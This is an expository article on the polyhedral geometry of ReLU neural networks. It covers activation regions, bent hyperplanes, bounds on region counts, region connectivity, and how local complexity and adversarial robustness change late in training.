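# The geometry of ReLU networks and what it can verify, detect and explain

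## What a ReLU network computes

A ReLU network is a neural network whose neurons apply the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). This function leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero, so its graph consists of two straight pieces that meet at zero. A network that combines many such functions also computes a function made of straight pieces. It divides the input space into regions with flat sides, and on each region its output is an affine function of the input, meaning a weighted sum of the input's coordinates plus a constant.

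Older networks mostly used smooth, S-shaped functions instead of ReLU. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2023) attributes the change partly to experiments from 2010 and 2011 in which ReLU, the simpler function, gave competitive results. The change also let researchers study neural networks with polyhedral geometry, the mathematics of shapes with flat faces, and with the optimization methods that operations researchers had built on it over several decades. Researchers have since tried to use the geometry to prove that networks behave safely, to detect unusual inputs and to explain outputs. Many language models now use smooth variants of ReLU, for which the description below is not exact.

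### Weights, biases and pre-activations

A fully connected network arranges its neurons in layers, and each neuron receives the outputs of all neurons in the layer before it. The neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant, its bias. The result is the neuron's pre-activation, and the neuron outputs the ReLU of it. A neuron is active on a given input if its pre-activation is positive. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero. The weights and biases are the network's parameters. Training adjusts them, and afterwards they normally stay fixed.

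Let the matrix W⁽ᵏ⁾ hold the weights of layer k, with one row per neuron, and let the vector b⁽ᵏ⁾ hold the biases. Write x for the input and set h⁽⁰⁾ = x. A network with L hidden layers (the layers before the output) computes, for k = 1, …, L,

z⁽ᵏ⁾ = W⁽ᵏ⁾h⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ᵏ⁾ and h⁽ᵏ⁾ = ReLU(z⁽ᵏ⁾),

where ReLU acts on each coordinate separately. The output is y = W⁽ᴸ⁺¹⁾h⁽ᴸ⁾ + b⁽ᴸ⁺¹⁾, usually with no ReLU at the end.

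A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is small enough to work out by hand:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), y = h1 + h2.

In a small example network, all biases are zero, W⁽¹⁾ has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and W⁽²⁾ is the single row (1, 1). At the input (3, 1), the pre-activations are 4 and 2, so both hidden neurons are active and the output is 6. At (1, 3), the pre-activations are 4 and −2, so the second neuron is inactive and the output is 4.

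### One affine map for each activation pattern

The activation pattern of an input is the list that says which neurons are active on it. With 1 for active and 0 for inactive, the pattern at (3, 1) is 11 and the pattern at (1, 3) is 10. ReLU is the only nonlinear step in the network, and the pattern settles what every ReLU does: an active neuron passes on its pre-activation and an inactive neuron passes on zero. Multiplication by a diagonal matrix has the same effect. Let D⁽ᵏ⁾ have a 1 on its diagonal for each active neuron of layer k and a 0 for each inactive one. Then h⁽ᵏ⁾ = D⁽ᵏ⁾z⁽ᵏ⁾, and every pre-activation becomes an affine function of the original input,

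z⁽ᵏ⁾ = V⁽ᵏ⁾x + c⁽ᵏ⁾.

The matrices and offsets follow layer by layer. The first layer has V⁽¹⁾ = W⁽¹⁾ and c⁽¹⁾ = b⁽¹⁾, and after that

V⁽ᵏ⁾ = W⁽ᵏ⁾D⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾V⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ and c⁽ᵏ⁾ = W⁽ᵏ⁾D⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾c⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ᵏ⁾.

The next step, k = L + 1, gives the output, and the pair V⁽ᴸ⁺¹⁾, c⁽ᴸ⁺¹⁾ is the local affine map. Its matrix is the product of the network's weight matrices with the rows of inactive neurons set to zero. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018) note in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* that one forward pass is enough to compute all of these matrices and offsets, with little extra effort.

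The same quantities determine where the map applies. An input x has the given pattern exactly when, in every hidden layer k,

Vᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾x + cᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ > 0 for each active neuron i, and Vᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾x + cᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ ≤ 0 for each inactive one,

where Vᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ is row i of the matrix. It may look circular to test a pattern with formulas that already assume it. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, remove the worry by induction. The first layer's pre-activations do not depend on any pattern, so the first set of inequalities is a direct test of the first layer's neurons. If an input passes, the formula for the second layer gives its true pre-activations there, so the second set of inequalities is a valid test too, and so on up the network.

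Each inequality keeps the inputs on one side of a flat boundary. The inputs that satisfy all of them form a convex polyhedron, called the activation region of the pattern. (Convex means that the straight line between any two points of the region stays inside it.) *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* (2019) points out that a region needs one inequality per hidden neuron. The description of a single region therefore stays manageable even in a deep network, but the maximum number of regions grows exponentially with depth.

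For the example network the recipe gives four regions:

| Pattern | Inequalities | Where it lies | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | x1 + x2 > 0 and x1 − x2 > 0 | right | 2x1 |
| 10 | x1 + x2 > 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | top | x1 + x2 |
| 01 | x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and x1 − x2 > 0 | bottom | x1 − x2 |
| 00 | x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | left | 0 |

The lines x2 = x1 and x2 = −x1 cross at the origin and divide the plane into four wedges, which are the regions. For pattern 10, the matrix D⁽¹⁾ deletes the second row of W⁽¹⁾, leaving (1, 1), so the output is x1 + x2. For pattern 11, it keeps both rows, which sum to (2, 0), so the output is 2x1. Neighbouring formulas agree where their wedges meet. For example, 2x1 and x1 + x2 are equal on the line x1 = x2, so the output is continuous there, although its slope changes.

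### Activation regions and linear regions

A linear region is a maximal connected set of inputs on which the network is one affine function. In the example the four formulas all differ, so each activation region is also a linear region, except for how the boundary points are assigned. In general a linear region can contain several activation regions. *Functional Dimension of Feedforward ReLU Neural Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues, 2022) gives a case with one input and two layers of one neuron each, h = ReLU(x) followed by y = ReLU(h − 1). The activation pattern changes at x = 0 and x = 1, which makes three activation regions. The output is zero on the first two, so they form a single linear region, and the first neuron's switch at x = 0 can't be detected from the output alone.

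Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, identify two ways in which activation regions merge. An entire layer may be inactive, so that differences between patterns in earlier layers don't affect the output, or two neighbouring regions may happen to have the same affine function. They also prove that for almost all parameters most activation regions lie in different linear regions, so merging on the scale of the tiny network above is not typical. A layer of several hundred neurons is much harder to switch off than a layer of one.

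The difference matters because activation regions belong to the parameters and linear regions belong to the function. Many parameter settings compute the same function. In the example, replacing h1 by ReLU(2x1 + 2x2) and halving its weight in the output changes two sets of weights and leaves y as it was. (Functional dimension, the subject of Grigsby and colleagues' paper, counts the independent small parameter changes that do alter the function.)

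Authors sometimes confuse the two kinds of region. Stargalla and colleagues collect six definitions of "linear region" from the literature, no two of them equivalent, and trace small errors in published work to this confusion. For one network with six hidden neurons, they count seven activation regions, five of which have full dimension, while definitions based on the function alone give four or three regions. The two-neuron example belongs to a family of one-layer networks for which they prove that all six definitions give the same count, which is four in this case.

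### How boundaries bend

A neuron in the first layer changes state where its pre-activation is zero, and for a nonzero weight vector that set is a hyperplane: a line if there are two inputs, a plane if there are three. In later layers the pre-activation is itself a piecewise affine function of x, and its zero set can have corners. To see one, let a second-layer neuron receive h1 and h2 from the example:

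h3 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − 2).

Its pre-activation is zero where h1 + h2 = 2, and the table shows what this equation becomes in each wedge. On the right it is 2x1 = 2, a vertical segment from (1, −1) to (1, 1). In the top wedge it is x1 + x2 = 2, a ray from (1, 1) running up and to the left. In the bottom wedge it is x1 − x2 = 2, a ray from (1, −1) running down and to the left. On the left it is 0 = 2, which no input satisfies. The pieces form one unbroken line that bends at (1, 1), on the line where h2 changes state, and at (1, −1), on the line where h1 does. Hanin and Rolnick prove this in general for almost all parameters. Inside any activation region of the earlier layers, a neuron's boundary is flat, so it can bend only where it meets the boundary of an earlier neuron.

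*On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements and the topological expressiveness* (Grigsby and Lindsey, 2020) defines these boundaries rigorously. A neuron in layer k defines a flat hyperplane in the space of outputs of layer k − 1. Its bent hyperplane is the set of all network inputs that the earlier layers map onto that flat hyperplane. For h3, the flat hyperplane is the line h1 + h2 = 2 in the plane with coordinates h1 and h2, and the bent hyperplane is the three-piece line just described. For consistency, the paper also uses the term for first-layer boundaries, which do not bend.

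Unlike a flat hyperplane, a bent one can close up on itself or consist of separate pieces. In *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, Gaines and Bi (2026) draw a network with three neurons in the first layer and one in the second, where the second-layer neuron's boundary is a closed ring of six segments. For an example with separate pieces, the pre-activation ReLU(x1) + ReLU(−x1) − 1 equals |x1| − 1, which is zero on the two parallel lines x1 = 1 and x1 = −1.

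Without the −2, the pre-activation of h3 would be h1 + h2, which is zero on the entire left wedge, so the boundary would be degenerate and have an area. Grigsby and Lindsey give a similar example, in which a bent hyperplane fills a quadrant. They exclude such cases by requiring the network to be transversal, which means that no neuron's pre-activation is zero throughout any region, face, edge or corner produced by the earlier layers. They prove that almost every choice of parameters satisfies this condition (the exceptions have volume zero in parameter space). This result is more reassuring for parameters that come from random initialization and training than for parameters that an engineer sets by hand. A network with several hidden layers and no biases is never transversal, because every pre-activation is zero at the origin.

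With h3 added, three of the four wedges split in two, and the network has seven activation regions. If h3 is the output, the four regions where it is inactive merge, because the output is zero on all of them, and four linear regions remain. Reversing the sign of its input, to give ReLU(2 − h1 − h2), keeps the same boundary but makes the output zero on the three outer regions instead. Their union is a linear region that is not convex, because it contains (0, 3) and (0, −3) but not their midpoint, the origin. Activation regions are always convex, which is why most algorithms work with them even when there are fewer linear regions.

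### The polyhedral complex

The regions of a network fit together without gaps or partial overlaps. Together with their faces, they form a polyhedral complex, which is a collection of polyhedra that contains every face of its members and in which any two members meet in a common face or not at all. The complex of the two-neuron example consists of four wedges, the four rays between them and one corner at the origin. The neuron h3 refines it into seven regions, nine edges and three corners.

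Grigsby and Lindsey build the complex for any ReLU network one layer at a time. The first layer's hyperplanes cut up the input space, and each later layer cuts the existing pieces along its own boundaries. The result is always a polyhedral complex, and the network is affine on every piece. They show that if the network is transversal, the full-dimensional pieces are exactly the activation regions with their boundaries included, and the bent hyperplanes make up everything of lower dimension.

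A computer can store a label for each piece instead of its shape. Masden's *Algorithmic Determination of the Combinatorial Structure of the Linear Regions* (2022) uses a sign sequence as the label, which records whether each neuron's pre-activation is positive, negative or zero on that piece. In the example, the right wedge has the label (+, +), the ray between the right and top wedges has (+, 0), and the origin has (0, 0). Under a condition that is somewhat stronger than transversality but still holds for almost all parameters, different pieces have different labels, and the labels determine which pieces are faces of others. Two regions that share a face differ in exactly one sign, that of the neuron whose boundary separates them. Drawing a node for each region and an edge for each shared face gives the connectivity graph. In the example, this graph is a ring of four nodes because opposite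 wedges touch only at the origin.

### Why an exact description looks useful

Verifying a property of a network means proving that it holds for every input in a stated set, for example that a controller's command stays below a limit for all sensor readings within some range. Testing can only sample such a set. The regions reduce verification to finitely many problems, each of which is to find the largest value of an affine function on a polyhedron, and linear programming solves these exactly. Even a single region can provide a guarantee. The distance from an input x to a region boundary is |Vᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾x + cᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾| divided by the length of Vᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾. At (3, 1) in the example, the two distances are about 2.83 and 1.41, so the network equals 2x1 within 1.41 of that point. Croce and colleagues use such distances to study classifiers. If the decision changes under the local affine map at a point closer to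 x than any region boundary, the distance to the nearest such point is exactly the size of the smallest input change that alters the decision. If a region boundary is closer, the distance to it is still a lower bound. Ordinary training leaves regions so small that this bound is of little use, so they propose training networks to have larger ones.

Detecting an anomalous input means recognizing that it is unlike the training data, so that the output deserves less trust. The output alone can be a poor guide to whether an input is anomalous. A straight path away from the data crosses finitely many boundaries and then stays in one region, where the output keeps growing at a constant rate unless the local affine map is flat along the path. In the example, y = 2x1 rises without limit to the right, regardless of where the training data lay. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far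 away from the training data* (2018) uses this piecewise affine structure to explain why some classifiers are most confident where they have the least evidence. The activation pattern records the state of every hidden neuron, so it carries more information than the output. A monitor could raise an alarm when an input lands in a region that no training example reached. How useful this alarm is depends on how often ordinary new inputs also land in such regions, which the definition of a region does not determine.

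Interpreting a computation means explaining, in terms a person can follow, how the network gets from an input to an output. The local affine map is attractive for this purpose because it is exact within its region. In the right wedge of the example, the output is 2x1, so x2 has no influence, because one neuron adds it and the other subtracts it. Someone who examined either neuron alone would wrongly conclude that x2 matters there. Across the line x2 = x1, the output becomes x1 + x2, and the two inputs count equally. An explanation therefore has to include the boundaries as well as the coefficients, and in an image classifier each region's map has a coefficient for every pair of pixel and class. Huchette and colleagues write only that networks can "potentially" be interpreted through their pieces, and that researchers have barely begun to answer the questions this raises.

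## How many regions there are and how they connect

Any method that goes through a network's regions one at a time depends on how many there are. For one hidden layer, a formula gives the exact number. For deeper networks, mathematicians have bounds on the maximum, which can grow exponentially with depth. Random and trained networks usually have far fewer regions than the maximum.

### One hidden layer

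Each of the n neurons in a single hidden layer contributes one flat hyperplane to the d-dimensional input space. Suppose the hyperplanes are in general position, which means that any k of them meet in a set of dimension d − k, and that more than d of them never meet at all. Random weights and biases satisfy this with probability 1. Let R(n, d) be the number of regions. When the last hyperplane joins the other n − 1, it splits some of the existing regions in two. The number of splits equals the number of pieces into which the other hyperplanes cut the new one. Since the new hyperplane is a space of dimension d − 1, there are R(n − 1, d − 1) such pieces, and

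R(n, d) = R(n − 1, d) + R(n − 1, d − 1), with R(0, d) = R(n, 0) = 1.

The solution is

R(n, d) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. The two-neuron example with two inputs has 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 regions, as before. Eight neurons on four inputs give 1 + 8 + 28 + 56 + 70 = 163, and Gaines and Bi found exactly 163 regions every time they trained a network of this shape and listed its regions.

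If there are at least as many inputs as neurons, the sum is 2ⁿ and every activation pattern occurs. If there are many more neurons than inputs, it is roughly nᵈ/d!, which grows moderately with the number of neurons but very fast with the number of inputs. The formula does not depend on the weights, so training a one-layer network moves its regions without changing how many there are, except at rare moments when the hyperplanes leave general position.

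### How depth multiplies regions

A deep network can produce many more regions because its later neurons can draw the same boundary in several places at once. Take a layer of two neurons that computes

T(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − ½).

Between x = 0 and x = 1, T rises from 0 to 1 and comes back down to 0. It folds the interval in half, so x and 1 − x land on the same point. A second layer applies T again. Its crease lies where T(x) = ½, which happens at both x = ¼ and x = ¾, so a single neuron creates two boundaries. T(T(x)) has four pieces on the interval, and k layers give 2ᵏ pieces. Ten layers use 20 neurons to make 1,024 pieces, while a single layer of 20 neurons on one input has only 21 regions.

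Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, extend the folding to d inputs. They divide a layer of n neurons into d groups, and each group folds one coordinate ⌊n/d⌋ times (the brackets mean rounding down). The layer then maps ⌊n/d⌋ᵈ separate boxes onto the same cube, and whatever the later layers draw in that cube appears in every box. If layer k has nₖ ≥ d neurons and there are L layers, some choice of parameters gives at least

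⌊n₁/d⌋ᵈ × … × ⌊n_{L−1}/d⌋ᵈ × R(n_L, d)

linear regions. For two inputs and four layers of 16 neurons, this is 64³ × 137, about 36 million. All 64 neurons in one layer would give 2,081.

Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2018), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, sharpen the construction and also prove an upper bound. The maximum is at most the sum of the products

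C(n₁, j₁) × C(n₂, j₂) × … × C(n_L, j_L),

where each jₖ runs from 0 to the smallest of d, nₖ and the differences nᵢ − jᵢ for all earlier layers i. For the four layers of 16, the two results place the maximum between about 73 million and 352 million.

The differences nᵢ − jᵢ account for lost dimensions. In a region where most neurons of a layer are inactive, the layer maps the region onto a space of few dimensions. Later layers can't restore the lost dimensions, so they can't cut that region into as many parts. A narrow early layer restricts all the layers after it for the same reason. Adding depth therefore does not always raise the maximum number of regions. Serra and colleagues show that if there are at least as many inputs as neurons, a single layer can produce more regions than several layers of equal width with the same total number of neurons. This applies to a network with 784 pixels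 as inputs and a few hundred neurons.

Networks can also be compared by their number of parameters instead of neurons. For networks with d inputs, T hidden layers, one output and at most Λ parameters, *Tight Asymptotic Bounds on the Maximum Number of Linear Regions* (2026) derives an upper bound of χᵀ Λ^(d⌈T/2⌉) on the number of regions, where χ = 1 + 1/1! + … + 1/d! and ⌈T/2⌉ is half the depth, rounded up. Only half the depth enters the exponent because the number of weights between two neighbouring layers is the product of their widths, so that product can be at most Λ.

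### Random networks have far fewer

The folding construction depends on carefully chosen parameters. Montúfar and colleagues point out that a small enough change to the parameters never reduces the number of linear regions, so networks with very many regions fill a positive volume of parameter space. But that volume may be tiny. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) took a network of 3n + 4 neurons that computes a sawtooth with 2ⁿ teeth. When they added random noise with standard deviation 0.1 to its weights and biases, most of the teeth disappeared.

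In their paper on activation patterns, Hanin and Rolnick prove a bound on the average. For a random network with N neurons in total and d ≤ N inputs, the expected number of activation regions that meet a large enough cube is at most

(volume of the cube) × (TN)ᵈ / d!,

where T is a constant. The arrangement of the neurons into layers doesn't appear, except through T. The theorem has these assumptions:

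- The weights have a joint probability density, and so do the biases once all the weights are known. Biases fixed at zero need a separate argument, and they only lower the count.
- The gradient of each neuron's pre-activation is not too large on average. For every input and every m ≥ 1, the mean of its length to the power m is at most Aᵐ for some constant A.
- The biases are spread out. Given all other parameters, the density of any k of them is at most Bᵏ for some constant B.
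- The network has one output, and no two connections share a weight, which excludes convolutional networks.

T depends only on A and B. Along a line through the input space, a neuron adds a boundary each time its pre-activation crosses zero. Many crossings would require either a steep pre-activation that swings over a wide range, or small swings and a bias that happens to fall within the narrow band they cover. The bound on gradients makes the first case unlikely, and the spread of the biases makes the second unlikely. A typical neuron therefore adds a roughly constant number of boundaries per unit length, at any depth, so each layer adds to the count, whereas folding would multiply it.

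Standard random initialization of a wide, fully connected network satisfies the assumptions. Training may not preserve them, because it could make the gradients large or coordinate the biases with the weights, so the evidence for trained networks is experimental. Hanin and Rolnick trained a network with three layers of 32 neurons to memorize random labels on points in the plane, a task on which extra regions should help. Their rule of thumb, Nᵈ/d!, predicts 96²/2 = 4,608 regions. The number of regions started near this value and stayed within a small multiple of it during training, whereas Serra and colleagues' bound for this architecture is 148 million. Hanin and Rolnick suggest that depth may help more by making networks easier to train than by letting them express more complicated functions.

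### An average region has at most 2d neighbours

Gaines and Bi prove that, for almost all parameters of a fully connected ReLU network with d inputs, regions have on average at most 2d neighbours in the connectivity graph, regardless of width and depth. The average region therefore has no more faces than a d-dimensional box, which has 2d. In principle, a single region could have many more neighbours, up to one for each neuron in the network, because each neuron contributes one of the inequalities that describe the region.

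The proof works by counting the pieces of the complex C. Let N_k(C) be the number of k-dimensional pieces, so that N_d(C) is the number of regions and N_{d−1}(C) is the number of faces between them. Each face separates two regions, so regions have 2N_{d−1}(C)/N_d(C) neighbours on average. To prove that this average is at most 2d, it is enough to show that N_{d−1}(C) ≤ d·N_d(C).

Choose a neuron in the last hidden layer, let h be its bent hyperplane, and let C − h be the complex without it. Putting h back splits one region for each (d − 1)-dimensional piece of h. It also adds those pieces as new faces, and it splits one old face for each (d − 2)-dimensional piece of h. In symbols,

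N_d(C) = N_d(C − h) + N_{d−1}(h),

N_{d−1}(C) = N_{d−1}(C − h) + N_{d−1}(h) + N_{d−2}(h).

We can check this with the neuron h3 from the earlier example, whose boundary has three edges and two corners. Adding this boundary to the four wedges and their four rays gives 4 + 3 = 7 regions and 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 edges, as found before.

Now suppose the inequality already holds for complexes with fewer neurons. It then holds for C − h, and also for h, which is a complex of dimension d − 1. This gives N_{d−1}(C − h) ≤ d·N_d(C − h) and N_{d−2}(h) ≤ (d − 1)·N_{d−1}(h). Substituting both into the second equation,

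N_{d−1}(C) ≤ d·N_d(C − h) + d·N_{d−1}(h) = d·N_d(C).

The argument doesn't depend on the shape of h, so it holds however often the boundary bends. In the example, the average is 18/7, or about 2.6, and the limit is 4.

Gaines and Bi also prove that every region has at least d neighbours if the first layer has at least d neurons. In a one-layer network, the average number of neighbours approaches 2d as the layer widens. For the network with 163 regions, the average is 6.28 and the limit is 8.

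Fan, Huang and colleagues had already observed in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Simple Polytopes* (2023) that regions have few faces. In random networks with three inputs and four layers of 40 neurons, most regions had between 4 and 10 faces. They also describe a network whose regions have about n faces on average, where n is the width of the first layer. This seems to contradict the limit of 2d. In their design, n hyperplanes meet at one point to form a cone, which the second layer slices repeatedly. The arrangement is degenerate, and each slice also cuts thin slivers off the neighbouring regions. These slivers vanish only as the weights grow to infinity, so at finite weights they count as regions and belong in the average.

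The same researchers examined a modified LeNet-5, a small convolutional network for images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels. Each region has 26,796 inequalities, and a random search around 200 random images found 1,677 faces on average. This is slightly more than 2d = 1,568, but it is a different kind of average. A random image is more likely to land in a large region than in a small one, and large regions may well have more faces. (Gaines and Bi's theorem does not cover convolutional layers either.)

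### Crossing from one region to another

The diameter of the connectivity graph is the largest number of faces that a shortest path between two regions has to cross. A straight line gives an upper bound. It crosses each first-layer hyperplane at most once, so it passes through at most n₁ + 1 of the first layer's regions. Inside each of these the second layer's boundaries are flat, so the line crosses each of them at most once and falls into at most n₂ + 1 parts. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Expressivity Saturation*, use this reasoning to prove that a line meets at most

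(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) … (n_L + 1)

affine pieces. Gaines and Bi obtain the same product as a bound on the diameter. The number of inputs doesn't appear, because a line is one-dimensional in any space. Serra and colleagues show that a network with one input and at least three neurons per layer can have exactly this many regions. The graph is then a single chain, so no bound that ignores d can be substantially better.

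The diameter can't be very small either. A region has at most N neighbours, so the number of regions within D steps grows at most like Nᴰ. The diameter is therefore at least roughly the logarithm of the number of regions divided by the logarithm of N.

To see how close real networks come to these limits, Gaines and Bi trained small networks to separate three clusters of random points and listed every region. They varied the number of inputs from 2 to 5, the depth from 1 to 4 and the width from 4 to 16, and ran five experiments for each combination. The table shows their results for four layers of 16 neurons, next to the exact count for one layer of 64 neurons.

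| Inputs d | Regions, four layers of 16 (mean) | Regions, one layer of 64 (formula) | Average neighbours | Limit 2d | Diameter (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,128 | 2,081 | 3.94 | 4 | 81 |
| 3 | 54,900 | 43,745 | 5.91 | 6 | 82 |
| 4 | 624,000 | 679,121 | 7.85 | 8 | 76 |
| 5 | 5.03 million | 8.30 million | 9.80 | 10 | 71 |

The deep and shallow networks have similar numbers of regions, which agrees with Hanin and Rolnick's claim that the number of neurons and inputs matters more than their arrangement. With two inputs, the trained networks have about 2,100 regions, while the best parameters would give at least 73 million. The average number of neighbours per region is already close to its limit. As the number of inputs rises from 2 to 5, the number of regions increases more than two-thousandfold, but the diameter hardly changes. The diameter is also far below its upper bound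 of 17⁴ = 83,521. The listed diameters are midpoints between computed upper and lower limits and can be too high. For one layer of four neurons on four inputs, Gaines and Bi list 5.5, but the true value is 4, since a straight line crosses each hyperplane at most once.

Dhayalkar (2025), whom Gaines and Bi cite, calls this graph the ReLU transition graph and relates it to the sizes of regions and to VC dimension, a standard measure of how many different labellings a family of classifiers can produce.

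### Where the data lie

Gaines and Bi also compared the regions that contain training data with the rest. They used MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and California Housing (house prices), and located 10,000 training points in each network's complex. On all three datasets, regions with data tended to have more neighbours than the others, and more than 2d, the limit on the average over all regions. When they repeated the MNIST computation after every epoch (one pass through the training data), the data gradually came to lie in regions with more neighbours.

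This result needs care because the complexes cover only the last layers of the image classifiers. For MNIST, Gaines and Bi listed all regions of the last three layers, which have eight neurons each, as functions of a hidden layer with five outputs. For CIFAR-10, they used the last two layers of 64 neurons, as functions of a hidden layer with ten outputs. Both hidden layers end in a ReLU, so their outputs are never negative, and regions that lie entirely among negative values can't contain any image. The comparison group may include such regions.

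For California Housing, they used the entire network, which has eight inputs and one layer of 128 neurons. They stopped the search after 8 million regions, as they did for CIFAR-10. The one-layer formula gives about 1.5 trillion regions for the housing network, so they reached roughly one in 190,000. These regions are not a random sample, because the search moved outward from a starting region through its neighbours. Only the MNIST comparison covers a complete complex, and even there, data points may be more likely to fall into large regions with many faces. Gaines and Bi write that they cannot yet fully explain the pattern.

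### What a region count says about behaviour

Two networks with the same number of activation regions can behave in completely different ways. For example, the one-layer formula gives the same count for a trained classifier and a random network of the same shape. Multiplying a network's output weights by −1 flips the sign of every output but doesn't change the regions.

A network with a huge number of linear regions can also compute a simple function. Suppose a network computes x plus one millionth of the ten-layer sawtooth from above, with one extra neuron per layer to carry x forward. On the interval from 0 to 1 it has 1,024 linear regions, but its output stays within a millionth of x and its slope stays between 0.998 and 1.002. If the factor is a thousandth instead, the number of regions is the same and the output is still within 0.001 of x, but the slope jumps between about 2 and slightly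 below 0. Someone reading the local affine maps would find the first network almost perfectly regular and the second erratic, though for most purposes both simply return their input.

Experiments suggest that the number of regions is a limited guide to a trained network's accuracy. Serra and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers and 22 neurons in total on MNIST and counted their regions exactly. Among networks with at least four neurons in each layer, they found initial evidence that accuracy was related to the number of regions. Networks with a very narrow layer could have many regions and still perform badly, because all information has to pass through that layer.

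A low count can also have more than one cause. Qi and colleagues trained networks with three layers of 32 neurons on randomly labeled points in a square. The networks began with about 1,150 regions in the square. After 10,000 epochs, those trained on 500 points had 3,929 regions on average, and those trained on 10,000 points had only 68. Fitting the 10,000 points required a more complicated function, but the networks failed to learn it and their decision boundary was ineffective. A network that solves an easy task might have just as few regions. The exact numbers may need replication, because the reported standard deviation at initialization is at most three regions, surprisingly small for independent random networks.

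A total count also weights every region equally, including regions that no realistic input reaches. Local complexity, which measures how densely the boundaries lie near the data, is more informative for predicting how a network behaves on its inputs. So is the amount by which the affine map changes across those boundaries.

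## How training moves the regions

Training changes a network's weights and biases, so the boundaries between its regions move. In many experiments, local complexity (the density of boundaries near the data) falls late in training. At about the same time, the networks appear to become more robust, meaning that small deliberate changes to an input less often change the predicted class. Researchers disagree about whether the moving boundaries cause this robustness and how much of it is real.

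### Counting boundaries around a data point

Most of the experiments below use a count that Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk introduced in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (2024). For a data point x, it works as follows:

1. Pick P random directions at right angles to one another, and move a distance r from x both ways along each. This gives 2P test points around x. The usual settings are P = 25 and r = 0.005.
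2. Run the test points through the network. In each layer, count the neurons whose pre-activation is positive at some test points and negative at others.
3. Add up the counts of all layers.

The reported figure is the average over about a thousand data points. In the three-neuron example from the first section, with x = (1.1, 0.9), r = 0.3 and the two coordinate axes as directions, the pre-activation of h1 is positive at all four test points. Those of h2 and h3 change sign, so the local complexity is 2. With the same r and directions, the local complexity at (3, 1) is 0.

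In the first layer, a flat boundary passes between the test points exactly when it cuts the shape they span, so the count is exact for that shape. But the shape has only 25 dimensions, far fewer than the 784 of an MNIST image. In later layers, the method can also miss boundaries. The pre-activation |x| − 1 from the first section has boundaries at −1 and 1, but test points at −1.5 and 1.5 both give 0.5, so the method counts neither. Such errors matter less for small r. In a convolutional network, Humayun and colleagues found little distortion for r up to 0.014 and a steep increase above that. They also compared the count with the exact number of regions at 20 stages of training, and the two rose and fell together.

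### Averaging over noisy biases

Patel and Montúfar (2025), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, define local complexity using a density, which is easier to use in proofs. They consider networks with one output and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every bias, which shifts the boundaries at random. They then divide the expected amount of boundary inside a small ball around x (a length for two inputs, an area for three) by the ball's volume. As the ball shrinks to a point, this ratio approaches a density f(x). Local complexity, LC, is the average of f over the data distribution.

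They assume that neighbouring activation regions have different slopes, and derive the formula

LC = Σᵢ E[ ‖∇zᵢ(x)‖ · φ(zᵢ(x)) · gᵢ(x) ], with φ(t) = exp(−t²/2σ²) / (σ√(2π)).

The sum runs over all neurons, and zᵢ is the pre-activation of neuron i before its own noise. The factor gᵢ(x) is 1 if a path of active neurons leads from neuron i to the output, and 0 otherwise. For a single neuron with z = wx + b, the noise puts the boundary in a short interval of length s around x with probability about |w| · s · φ(wx + b). This explains the first two factors. A neuron therefore contributes mainly when its pre-activation is within a few σ of zero.

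This version depends on σ and on the scale of the weights. If we multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the function and the boundaries stay the same. But the noise becomes ten times smaller relative to the pre-activation, so LC changes. Humayun and colleagues' count stays the same because it uses only signs. Neither version measures how much the affine map changes at a boundary.

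### The late fall

Grokking is an improvement in a network's performance on new data long after the network has fitted its training data almost perfectly. Training can still change the network at that stage because correctly classified examples can have a nonzero loss, as *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) explains.

Humayun and colleagues looked for a similar delay in robustness. They attacked test images with projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes an image in small steps that increase the loss, without moving any pixel by more than a limit ε. They then measured adversarial accuracy, the share of attacked images that the network still classifies correctly. In their basic experiment, they trained a network with four layers of width 200 on 1,000 MNIST digits for 100,000 steps. Local complexity fell, rose while the network fitted the training data, and fell again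 from about step 10,000. Adversarial accuracy began to rise at about the same step, long after ordinary test accuracy had levelled off.

A ResNet18 (a convolutional network with connections that skip layers) behaved similarly on CIFAR-10 photographs. Its adversarial accuracy started rising after 10,000 steps and nearly matched its test accuracy after 200,000. Humayun and colleagues call this pattern delayed robustness and also report it for other image networks and for a small language model trained on Shakespeare.

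Region boundaries that move away from the data gather near the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. Humayun and colleagues call this region migration. In one MNIST network, they counted the regions exactly in four squares of equal area. The two squares near the decision boundary contained 123,156 and 88,362 regions, and the two farther away contained 33,273 and 32,018. *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* (2025) also describes how complexity keeps falling after the training loss levels off, as measured by a version of local complexity and by a separate entropy-based measure.

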